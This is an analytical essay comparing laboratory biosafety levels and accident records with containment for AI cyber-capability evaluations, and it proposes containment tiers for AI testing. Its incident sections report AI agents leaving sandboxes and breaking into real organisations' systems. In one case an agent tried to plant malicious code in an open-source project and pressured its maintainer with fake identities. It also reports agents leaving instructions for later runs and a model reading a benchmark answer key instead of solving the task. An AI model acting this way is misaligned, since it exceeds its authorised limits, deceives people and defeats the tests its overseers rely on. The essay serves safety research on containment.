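# Containment Standards for AI Cyber-Capability Evaluations: Lessons from Biocontainment Incidents

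## Cyber capability tests and biological containment levels

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful. In a cyber evaluation, testers give a model a computer, a target and an instruction to break in, then record how far it gets. AI developers do this before release to help decide which protections the product needs. If the model is good at breaking in, the testers have a working attacker on their own machines and must keep its attacks away from everyone else's, which they do not always manage to do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three more organisations had been affected.

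Laboratories that grow dangerous pathogens have faced a similar problem for much longer than AI evaluators have. They work at graded containment levels, follow inspection and reporting rules, and have decades of recorded escapes to learn from. AI testing differs in some ways, but it needs many of the same safeguards.

### Flags and ranges

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, which human security specialists also use for training. According to Anthropic, the testers hide a piece of secret information (the "flag") on another machine in the network, give the model a fictional scenario, and let it choose how to retrieve the flag. In one Anthropic scenario, the model played an employee of an invented company and attacked that company's internal systems inside a private test environment. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or does not.

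A run is one attempt at a test task by an AI agent, which is a model with tools and permission to act over many steps. Results vary between runs, so testers repeat each task. They also limit how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each run can use. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five runs at each of 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. The tasks range from ones suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to ones that require a specialist with ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of such tasks a year later.

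Flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network used as a target for attack exercises, and an agent has to chain many steps together to get through it. The speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* adds that a range should resemble the systems the testers care about, and that its layout should force an agent to backtrack and to apply what it learned in one part of the network to another.

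AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company network, with about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. A model gets up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

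AISI drew conclusions from those early results only about small, weakly defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 out of 12. This is a concern for containment because the agents found routes through the network that its builders had not intended, and test environments, which people also build, may have unintended routes too.

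Developers run many of these tests themselves, often with contractors. Anthropic's partner Irregular supplied the environments where Anthropic's three incidents began. The security firm SpecterOps builds and sells ranges, and its page *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a note from AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research. Governments also run tests. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts in a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. So one organisation may own the model while another runs the network it attacks. Anthropic traced its incidents to a misunderstanding with its contractor over whether the machines could reach the internet.

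### Why testers remove safeguards and grant tools

A released model usually has filters and monitors that block or flag dangerous requests, and the developer can add or remove these without changing the model itself. Testing with safeguards off means testing the model without them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

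Anthropic does so because it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. A test of the filtered product would partly measure the filters, which can fail or be removed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot monitor.

"Safeguards off" is ambiguous. In Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without their filters and monitors but kept their safety training, which teaches a model to behave acceptably. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Whoever sets the containment for a test should know which version will be used. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in the incidents. Turning them off therefore removed a barrier that would probably have worked, and left containment entirely to the isolation of the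 test environment.

The tools are easier to justify, because a model that can only produce text cannot break into anything. Testers therefore give it a way to run commands and a network to run them on. They confine the effects to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent is meant to stay. In Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, the model runs outside the sandbox, and Inspect passes the model's commands in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the agent has, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and what the agent can reach over the network.

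Network access is the most disputed axis. Outbound access means any path, direct or through another service, from the sandbox to the internet or to other systems. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations are supposed to have none. But real attackers can use the internet, and AISI points out that testers can hardly predict which tools an agent will need for a long task. AISI also listed blocked internet access as a limitation of some earlier sandboxes. After its incidents, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds against its risk.

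### The four biosafety levels

Containment in a biology laboratory combines equipment, the building and working habits. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* defines the purpose of containment as reducing or eliminating the exposure of laboratory workers, other people and the outside environment to hazardous agents. Primary barriers are close to the hazard and include sealed tubes, gloves and biosafety cabinets, which are ventilated enclosures that draw air away from the worker's face. Secondary barriers are the surrounding room and building, including their doors, airflow and waste treatment. If someone drops a flask outside the cabinet, the primary barrier has failed and the room has to contain what escaped.

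The United States groups these measures into four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below.

| Level | Example organism | Working practices | Primary barriers | Secondary barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium that rarely harms healthy adults | Standard laboratory hygiene | None required | Open bench and a sink |
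| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Limited access, warning signs, care with needles and blades | Cabinet for work that splashes or creates aerosols; coat, gloves, face protection as needed | Autoclave (steam steriliser) |
| BSL-3 | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the cause of tuberculosis | Controlled access; decontamination of all waste and of laboratory clothing | Cabinet for all open handling; respirators as needed | Self-closing double doors; inward airflow; no recirculation of exhaust air |
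| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | Fully enclosed cabinet, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone with dedicated air and decontamination systems |

The steps between biosafety levels follow the ways a worker can become infected. *Salmonella* has to get into the mouth, so at BSL-2 careful handling and a cabinet for the messier work provide most of the necessary protection. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so a leak from the cabinet can infect someone across the room, and at BSL-3 the room becomes a serious barrier too. At BSL-4, where an infection is often fatal, the worker and the organism do not share air at all.

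The trade magazine Lab Manager warns against reading such a table as a list of organisms with fixed levels. A risk assessment determines the level, and the same organism can call for different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. The manual behind the levels is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health. The first edition appeared in 1984. The CDC says the manual is advisory and not intended as regulation, but recognises that some people use it that way.

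### What AI Safety Levels govern

The biosafety comparison entered AI company policy in September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about catastrophic risk. The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that clearly had no catastrophic potential, such as a program that only plays chess. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was classified as ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became too capable for its protections.

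It left ASL-4 and above undefined on the grounds that the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had yet built, whereas the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account from a research institute, nonetheless describes company frameworks of this type as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

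The 2023 policy also used the word "containment", but its containment measures were designed to keep thieves out rather than to keep something in, as a biosafety cabinet does. Anthropic defined containment risks as those that come from merely possessing a powerful model, and gave theft of the model and a model escaping by itself during internal use as examples. The measures in the containment column of its table, however, were requirements for storing model weights. ASL-3 required security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense.

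Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version effective from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now uses ASLs only to describe the protections on existing models. For future models, the company asks for an argument that the risk is low, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. The ASL-3 protections include filters on what the model will answer, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those filters, continual searches for ways around the filters, and security controls.

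ASL-3 safeguards do very little to contain a model during a cyber evaluation. Testers turn the filters off on purpose. Security for the weights stays in place, but an agent can attack a third party's server while its weights remain in the developer's data centre. Anthropic found no sign in its three incidents that a model had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. A developer could meet every ASL-3 requirement and still run its tests in a sandbox with an open path to the internet.

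Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a separate heading for sandboxing in training and evaluations. After the incidents, the company wrote that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. AISI's sandboxing protocol comes closer to a graded scheme because it helps testers match isolation to the risk of a particular evaluation.

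### The parts of a containment standard

A fuller standard would define containment tiers for AI evaluations, which would be graded sets of requirements similar to laboratory biosafety levels. Testers would begin by choosing a tier, which is harder than in biology. A laboratory that orders a tuberculosis culture generally knows what it will receive, whereas AI testers run the evaluation because they do not know what the model can do. The jump in capability between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggests that results from a month earlier may be out of date.

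The tier then determines the barriers. The sandbox is the primary barrier, and the wider network and accounts around it are the secondary ones. Someone must check that these barriers work before the first run. Anthropic lists validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Next, testers can design the task itself to be less hazardous, much as a microbiologist can work with a weakened strain. Anthropic thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether.

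During the runs, a person or an automated monitor has to notice an escape while there is still time to stop it. Afterwards, testers should report near misses (failures that could have caused a release or harm but did not) as well as actual harm, since other testers may be running the same faulty set-up.

Finally, people who do not answer to the tester should carry out inspections. American laboratories must register and accept inspections to hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a federal list. After its incidents, Anthropic voluntarily opened talks with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, about a review with access to all the transcripts.

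## What the two incident records count

Testers who borrow biology's safeguards need to know how often and why those safeguards fail. Biologists have published several large counts of laboratory accidents, but one count may include every spill outside a safety cabinet and another only the people who fell ill. The AI cases are few and became public in July and August 2026. The testers involved also counted different things.

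### Infections, exposures and escapes

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched medical journals and three online collections of laboratory incidents. They kept 94 reports, which described 309 infections with 51 different pathogens. Eight people died. Half of the infections (154) came from one type of *Salmonella*, and 109 of those belonged to a single outbreak among students and staff of American teaching and clinical laboratories. The 109 include some children who lived with someone from one of the laboratories.

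The same review lists 16 accidental escapes. In 12 of them, the pathogen got past the secondary barriers into the outside world. In the other four, it left its cabinet or storage but stayed inside the laboratory. One of these four, the 2014 discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in a cold store at the US National Institutes of Health, infected nobody. An escape from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, led to 10,528 brucellosis infections. The review counts each as one escape, so the total of 16 is a poor guide to harm.

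Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, looked at fewer pathogens but used a wider range of sources. They included both accidents and deliberate releases involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar precautions. Besides journals, they used press reports and government records that campaigners had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They found 71 events, only three of which were in an earlier review of medical papers, so a survey that relies on journals probably misses most events of this kind. Manheim and Lewis did not search systematically, and they describe their list as a lower bound. It also needs some correcting, since their table classes smallpox and cowpox, both viral diseases, as bacterial.

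Regulators get their figures from compulsory reports instead. The Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees American laboratories that hold select agents, received 273 reports of releases in 2024, nine of losses and none of thefts. It defines a release as anything that exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers, so a tube that breaks outside a cabinet can count even if nothing escapes the room. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill or spread beyond a laboratory. The Program received slightly more than one release report for each of the 230 organisations registered that year, on average. Of the nine reported losses, one involved missing material that the laboratory later found, and the other eight were record-keeping errors.

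An earlier U.S. federal report, available on The Black Vault, an online archive of released government documents, presented releases differently. It lists 46 possible releases. Officials considered five of them confirmed, having identified those five because seven laboratory workers fell ill. If officials had confirmed only releases identified through illness in 2024, the count for that year would have been zero.

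The number of release reports has also grown. Laboratories filed 639 from 2004 to 2010, or about 91 a year, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. A letter to the US health secretary, published by the conservative legal group Judicial Watch, gives 193 for 2018, and there were 273 in 2024. The number of registered organisations has generally fallen since 2015, so it does not explain the recent increase. Either accidents have become more common or laboratories have become more willing to report them, and the counts alone do not show which.

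Unlike most countries, Canada has a national system that covers ordinary pathogens as well as the most dangerous ones and records how many laboratories could have filed a report. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analyses 185 incident reports from 2024. Of these, 102 concerned possible exposure to a pathogen. Investigators ruled out exposure in 31 incidents and confirmed it in 71, which affected 132 people. One of the 71 led to a confirmed infection and two led to suspected infections. With 1,052 active licences, the rate was 67.5 confirmed exposure incidents per 1,000 licences. The average for 2016 to 2023 was 55.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

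Laboratory accidents look much more dangerous in one of these records than in the other. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,126 reported incidents worldwide, with 81 fatalities and 148 outbreaks of five or more cases. The American regulator recorded 273 releases, none of which caused a death or an outbreak. Better equipment and treatment may explain some of the gap, since the global collection goes back to 1900. People are also much more likely to write up an accident that kills someone than a broken tube.

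### Human error, procedure and equipment

Blacksell et al. and the Canadian analysts both sort their incidents by cause. The largest category in each record concerns what people did, but the two sets of categories do not match.

| | Infections worldwide, 2000–2021 (Blacksell and colleagues) | Escapes worldwide, 2000–2021 (Blacksell and colleagues) | Exposures in Canada, 2024 (Tran and colleagues) |
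|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 309 people | 16 events | 71 incidents |
| Causes per case | One | One | Several |
| Human error | Included under procedure | Included under procedure | 62% |
| Procedure | 69.3% | 62.5% | 38% |
| Equipment or engineering | No such category | 6.3% | 33.8% |
| Unknown or not stated | 13.3% | 31.3% | Not listed |

Blacksell and colleagues define a procedural error as any identified or suspected breach of safety procedures, including poor training, the wrong protective equipment and mishandled specimens. They count needlestick injuries (7.4%) and spills (7.1%) separately, although many of these must also have involved someone's mistake. The review has no category for equipment failure among the infections, so readers cannot conclude from it that equipment failure rarely infects anyone. Equipment failure appears only among the escapes, where its 6.3% share is a single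 case, the 2007 leak of foot-and-mouth virus from old drains at Pirbright in England.

The 69.3% is also high in large part because of one *Salmonella* type, the one behind the big American outbreak. Procedural errors caused about 214 of the 309 infections, and 150 of those 214 were of this type. Excluding that type, procedural errors caused 64 of the remaining 155 infections, or 41%.

The Canadian figures add up to far more than 100% because a laboratory can name several root causes for one incident, and the average was 2.35. Human factors were a cause in 44 of the 71 incidents (62%) but made up only 26% of the 167 causes named. The definitions also overlap. "Human factors" includes failing to follow the correct procedure, and the category for standard operating procedures includes documents that staff did not follow correctly. The equipment category covers devices that failed or were wrong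 for the job, and poor quality control.

In Canada, equipment contributed to a third of the incidents, and a typical incident had more than one cause. An organisation that fixed only the human causes would often leave another cause in place. Neither source supports the idea that careless people cause most accidents and that better training would prevent them.

The unknown cases are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,058 people affected by incidents from 2016 to 2024, of whom 36 became infected. The route of exposure was unknown for 31% of the infected people but only 10% of the others. This makes sense because someone who sees a spill can report and describe it, while an infected worker may have noticed nothing until symptoms began, leaving investigators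 to guess what happened days or weeks earlier. Cause statistics therefore describe visible accidents best and are less informative about the accidents that infect people.

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the worldwide search to 2024 and found 712 infections in 250 reports. It concluded that most causes are unknown or under-reported, although an earlier review by Blacksell, one of its co-authors, had put only 13.3% of infections in the unknown or unstated groups. The later conclusion is a good reason to treat the 69.3% as a rough description of the published cases and not as an estimate for laboratories in general.

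### From accident counts to an escape rate

A simple formula turns a yearly accident rate into a forecast. Suppose that every laboratory has the same probability *p* of an escape in any year, and that escapes are independent of each other. One laboratory then gets through one year without an escape with probability 1 − *p*. To find the chance that a group of laboratories gets through several years without one, multiply 1 − *p* by itself once for every laboratory and year. The probability *P* of at least one escape is whatever remains:

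P = 1 − (1 − p)^(labs × years)

Finding *p* is the hard part. One way is to use the counts in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Of the 639 American release reports from 2004 to 2010, 11 involved infections, and the country had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008. If the number of laboratories was the same in all seven years, they accumulated 9,534 laboratory-years. Dividing 11 by 9,534 gives a *p* of 0.00115. For 100 laboratories over ten years, *P* is then 1 − 0.99885^1000, or 68%.

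That 68% is the probability of a reported infection. None of the 11 reports involved further transmission, so there were no observed escapes into the community, but *p* could still be above zero. For no escapes in 9,534 laboratory-years, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit at three divided by the number of trials, or 0.00031. With that value, *P* falls to 27%. The seven years of data are therefore compatible with a risk of an escape over the next 1,000 laboratory-years anywhere from almost zero to about 27%.

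The denominator is also doubtful. The release reports cover only select agents, while the 1,362 laboratories include every BSL-3 laboratory in the country, and many of those may hold no select agents. The true rate of infection for laboratories that do hold them should be higher than 0.00115. Infections that nobody recognised or reported would raise it further.

Accidents are also not independent. Manheim and Lewis describe a researcher at Texas A&M University who caught brucellosis in 2006 while cleaning a supposedly foolproof aerosol chamber. The same chamber was involved in exposures at two other universities that year. Shared faults make accidents cluster, so for a given average rate, the formula overstates the chance of at least one accident and understates the chance of several at once.

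Using one *p* for all laboratories, from hospital laboratories to vaccine factories and BSL-4 suites, also hides large differences between them. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues found that deaths depended mainly on how dangerous the pathogen was, while outbreaks depended more on how and where people worked.

### The AI cases

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, an article in a trade publication for legal and security staff, compares the cases that became public in July and August 2026. The summary below draws on that article and on Anthropic's and AISI's own published accounts.

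| Model developer or tester | Barrier that failed | What the model reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A service next to the sandbox had a flaw that nobody knew about | Production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic | Machines that should have been offline had internet access | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic searched its old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
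| AISI | AISI had allowed internet access, and nobody was watching the runs live | Real people and open-source projects | AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic |
| Meta | An evaluator's misconfiguration gave the model internet access | Systems of a company that Meta has not named | Not stated |
| Moonshot AI | A network filter allowed more than the task needed | The answers to the test | The testing firm found it when it evaluated the model |

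AISI's case is the only one in the table in which testers caught a model during the evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the behaviour to 25–28 July. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

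Meta has disclosed the least about its incident. It confirmed that the evaluator's mistake gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at another company. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model also changed that company's internal systems, but Meta has not confirmed this. Meta had not released a full incident report when ComplexDiscovery published its comparison.

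The evaluator was Irregular, also the contractor in Anthropic's three incidents. An Irregular spokesperson said that the Meta incident arose from the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular also ran the environment in an incident involving OpenAI models that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. Counting by developer gives three separate cases, but all of them involved Irregular. As with the aerosol chamber, they are not independent evidence of how often test environments fail.

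In the Moonshot case, Frontier Security, an American testing firm, was evaluating Kimi K3 with AISI's benchmark software. Its network filter was supposed to let the sandbox fetch software packages and little else, but it also allowed connections to the code-hosting site GitHub. The model found the benchmark's answer key there and read it instead of solving the task. The case did not involve a break-in at another organisation, and ComplexDiscovery does not class it as an escape, because the filter permitted the connection.

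The public account comes from Frontier, and ComplexDiscovery quotes no statement from Moonshot. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails that would have stopped the behaviour. He may be right, but a narrower filter in Frontier's test would also have stopped it. The case still belongs in a containment record. Under the American definition of a release, a laboratory must report a pathogen that gets outside its primary barrier even if nobody is harmed.

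### One in 23,500 and one in 12

Anthropic and AISI both say how many runs they examined, so a rate can be calculated for each. ComplexDiscovery gives no such total for the other cases. Anthropic found that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. Using the formula for laboratory escapes, the chance of at least one such run in a batch of 50 is 0.2% at Anthropic's rate and 99% at AISI's.

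Neither number is suitable for a tester planning 50 runs, because the two organisations chose their denominators very differently. Anthropic searched all the runs in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access. AISI's 122 runs all come from the one evaluation that set off an alarm. AISI has run many other evaluations and is still checking past ones for similar behaviour. Including those runs would very probably lower its rate, perhaps by a lot. A laboratory that calculated its accident rate only from the week of an accident would also get a high figure.

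The numerators also differ. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to an organisation's systems. AISI counted any distinct action outside the limits of the test, including failed attempts, and the most serious ones failed. AISI's count would probably be much lower than ten under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's count might be higher than six under AISI's, which would also include cases where a model reached the internet and attacked something unsuccessfully.

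Even the six runs could be counted differently. Anthropic groups them into three incidents because four of them hit the same organisation in the same fictional scenario. In another incident, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. Anthropic lists one affected organisation for that incident, the company whose systems the model then entered. The same events can therefore be counted as three organisations, six runs or more than a dozen computers.

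The models were also in different situations. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, so they mostly took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. AISI's agents had internet access by design. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

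The counts depend heavily on which models were tested. Of the seven models AISI tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs, though with so few runs their true rate could still be as high as 7%. One of Anthropic's six breaching runs involved Mythos 5, but Anthropic does not break its 141,006 runs down by model, so that model's rate cannot be compared across the two records.

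AISI's runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The ten runs are closer to one outbreak with several cases than to ten separate failures, so a percentage calculated from them has little statistical meaning.

The organisations also searched differently. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of a small set of transcripts. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so it must have relied heavily on automated searches. Those searches were designed to find internet access from environments that should have been sealed, so they could miss an agent that misbehaved in some other way.

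### What neither record includes

Biologists sometimes find accidents that nobody noticed when they happened. Manheim and Lewis describe routine blood tests that revealed antibodies in laboratory workers, a sign of an earlier infection. Stored transcripts can similarly reveal missed incidents in AI tests. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and it found them in July only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it reached had not detected anything. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts or never searched them, these incidents might have stayed unknown.

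The amount of activity that produced the accidents is unclear in both fields. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* estimates that there are several thousand BSL-3 facilities worldwide but notes that no official figure exists. Blacksell and colleagues therefore cannot say how many laboratory-years produced the 16 escapes they counted. AI testers have no equivalent of Canada's list of licences. Given Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the industry total must be large, but its size is unknown, as is the number of runs on machines with a working internet connection.

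People also have little reason to disclose what they find. According to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, few countries require laboratories to report accidents at all. Workers may fear blame, and laboratories may fear losing funding. As a result, the record is most complete where someone has searched for accidents. A campaign group called the Sunshine Project requested accident records for 2003 to 2006 from many American universities, and many of Manheim and Lewis's detailed cases come from its work. They think their list contains few earlier events more because records were poor than because laboratories were safer.

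The cluster of AI cases in the summer of 2026 probably has a similar explanation. Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents that had taken place over several months. Anthropic has asked other developers to search their own transcripts. Until they say whether they have done so, a developer that has reported no incidents may have had none or may not have checked.

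## Choosing the containment level for a piece of work

AISI's barriers worked as configured, whereas in the other 2026 incidents a barrier was flawed or misconfigured. AISI's agents could reach real people because it had deliberately given them internet access, and it had last assessed the risk when models were weaker. In a biology laboratory, this would be a mistake in choosing the containment level, which laboratories set before work begins and should revisit when the work changes.

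### How biologists assign a level

The CDC calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the core principle of its biosafety manual. A protocol is the written plan for an experiment, so the assessment covers what people will do with an organism as well as the organism itself. The sixth edition divides the process into six steps, most of which appear in summaries by Tradeline, a company that publishes news about laboratory construction, and Stony Brook University. A laboratory that wanted to test new drugs on tuberculosis bacteria would go through them roughly like this:

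1. The laboratory assesses the organism: how easily it infects people, how it spreads, how ill it makes them and whether a treatment exists. A strain that resists the usual drugs is more dangerous than one that does not.
2. It looks for hazards in the procedure. Shaking a concentrated liquid culture can put bacteria into the air, whereas a sample that someone has already killed with heat poses little risk.
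3. It chooses a biosafety level and adds any precautions that this particular work needs beyond the standard ones.
4. Before work starts, a biosafety professional, a subject expert and the institution's biosafety committee review the choice. The manual strongly recommends this review, and regulators or funders may require it.
5. The laboratory's director checks that the staff have the necessary skills and that the safety equipment works.
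6. The laboratory keeps reviewing its precautions for as long as the work continues.

*Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from an earlier edition, gives laboratory directors and lead scientists an important share of the responsibility, alongside biosafety committees and safety professionals. The person who wants to run the experiment usually proposes the containment level, and people with less to gain from the experiment can object. American rules for research on genetically modified organisms have long required biosafety committees to include at least two members from outside the institution.

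### Modified bird flu at BSL-3 or BSL-4

Experts can go through every step and still choose different levels. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The wild virus rarely passes from person to person, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. Both teams worked at BSL-3 with extra precautions, and other scientists asked whether that was enough.

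In the journal *mBio* in 2012, Michael Imperiale and Michael Hanna argued for handling the modified H5N1 viruses at BSL-4, while the virologist Adolfo García-Sastre defended enhanced BSL-3. The case for enhanced BSL-3 was partly that BSL-4 is mainly for organisms with no vaccine or treatment, whereas antiviral drugs and experimental vaccines existed for H5N1. Researchers had also worked with the reconstructed 1918 pandemic flu virus at enhanced BSL-3. The case for BSL-4 was that nobody knew whether the modified viruses could spread between people, and researchers could not test this ethically. If the viruses did spread, one infected worker could start a pandemic before manufacturers had made enough vaccine.

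Canada's public health agency required its highest containment level for such viruses. American officials settled on BSL-3 with added requirements in 2013.

Both sides had the same evidence from the ferret experiments. They differed mostly on how much weight to give to an unlikely but enormous harm, and no list of criteria can settle that. So it matters a great deal who makes the decision and which way they lean when evidence is missing. The American manual generally recommends caution, even if the safeguards later prove stricter than necessary.

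### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

Earlier editions of the World Health Organization's manual sorted pathogens into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels. Many readers wrongly concluded that a pathogen in group 3 needs a level 3 laboratory whatever the procedure. A technician who looks for tuberculosis in a patient's sputum under a microscope releases few bacteria into the air and can usually work on an open bench with good ventilation, but growing bacteria from the same sample is far more dangerous.

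The fixed levels were also expensive. A country that believed it needed BSL-3 for all tuberculosis work might build laboratories it could not afford to maintain, and a BSL-3 room with broken ventilation does not provide the protection it was built for.

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* (fourth edition, 2020) starts with a cycle of risk assessment. Staff gather information, evaluate the risks, develop a strategy to control them, put the measures in place and review the result. To evaluate a risk, they consider its likelihood and consequence separately. WHO defines likelihood as the potential for an exposure or a release outside the laboratory, and consequence as the severity of the outcome, which can include illness, infection without symptoms or contamination of the environment.

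The WHO still grades containment, dividing its measures into three groups. Core requirements apply to every laboratory and are enough for most diagnostic work. If the assessment finds a higher risk, staff choose heightened control measures that address it, whereas BSL-2 and BSL-3 are fixed sets of measures. Maximum containment measures, which resemble BSL-4, are for the most dangerous work.

An AI standard with four fixed levels would copy the feature that the WHO gave up. It would probably also suit the work poorly. The same model might be tested first on finding flaws in a file of source code, which requires no network, and then on attacking a cyber range with internet access. A single level for the model would be too strict for the first task or too lax for the second.

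One advantage of fixed packages is that outsiders can check them. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has double doors but will find it much harder to tell whether a risk assessment was honest. An organisation under pressure to finish a test before a product launch also has a motive to rate the risk as low. A sensible compromise for AI would be a set of core requirements that no tester can waive, with further measures chosen for each test. Live monitoring and a check of every internet path would be good candidates for the core.

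### Translating the criteria for AI

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels took their numbering from biology but mostly governed released products and the security of model weights. Others have tried to translate the biological criteria one at a time. In one version, infectivity and transmissibility become a model's ability to copy itself and how fast it does so, and severity becomes how much harm it could cause. Developers would publish a summary of each model's hazards, as the American manual does for known pathogens.

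Self-copying is a poor guide to the containment level a cyber evaluation needs. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that a model had copied itself, and none of AISI's agents tried to break out of the sandbox. Yet models in both cases acted against real targets. The closer equivalent of a route of infection is the network path between the agent and everyone else's systems. The American criteria also include the nature of the work, which for an AI test means the task, the tools and the connections.

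AI testers have less personal incentive than microbiologists to choose a high enough containment level, because a level that is too low mostly endangers strangers, whereas a microbiologist who makes the same mistake may catch the disease. This strengthens the case for making AI testers' rules binding, or at least for giving someone else a say in the level.

AISI's classification of sandboxes starts from the test environment rather than the model. It has separate axes for tools, host and network, whose risks a single level would combine. To protect the host, AISI's toolkit offers software containers for simpler tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. A virtual machine separates the agent from the host more strongly because it has its own operating system core, whereas containers share the host's.

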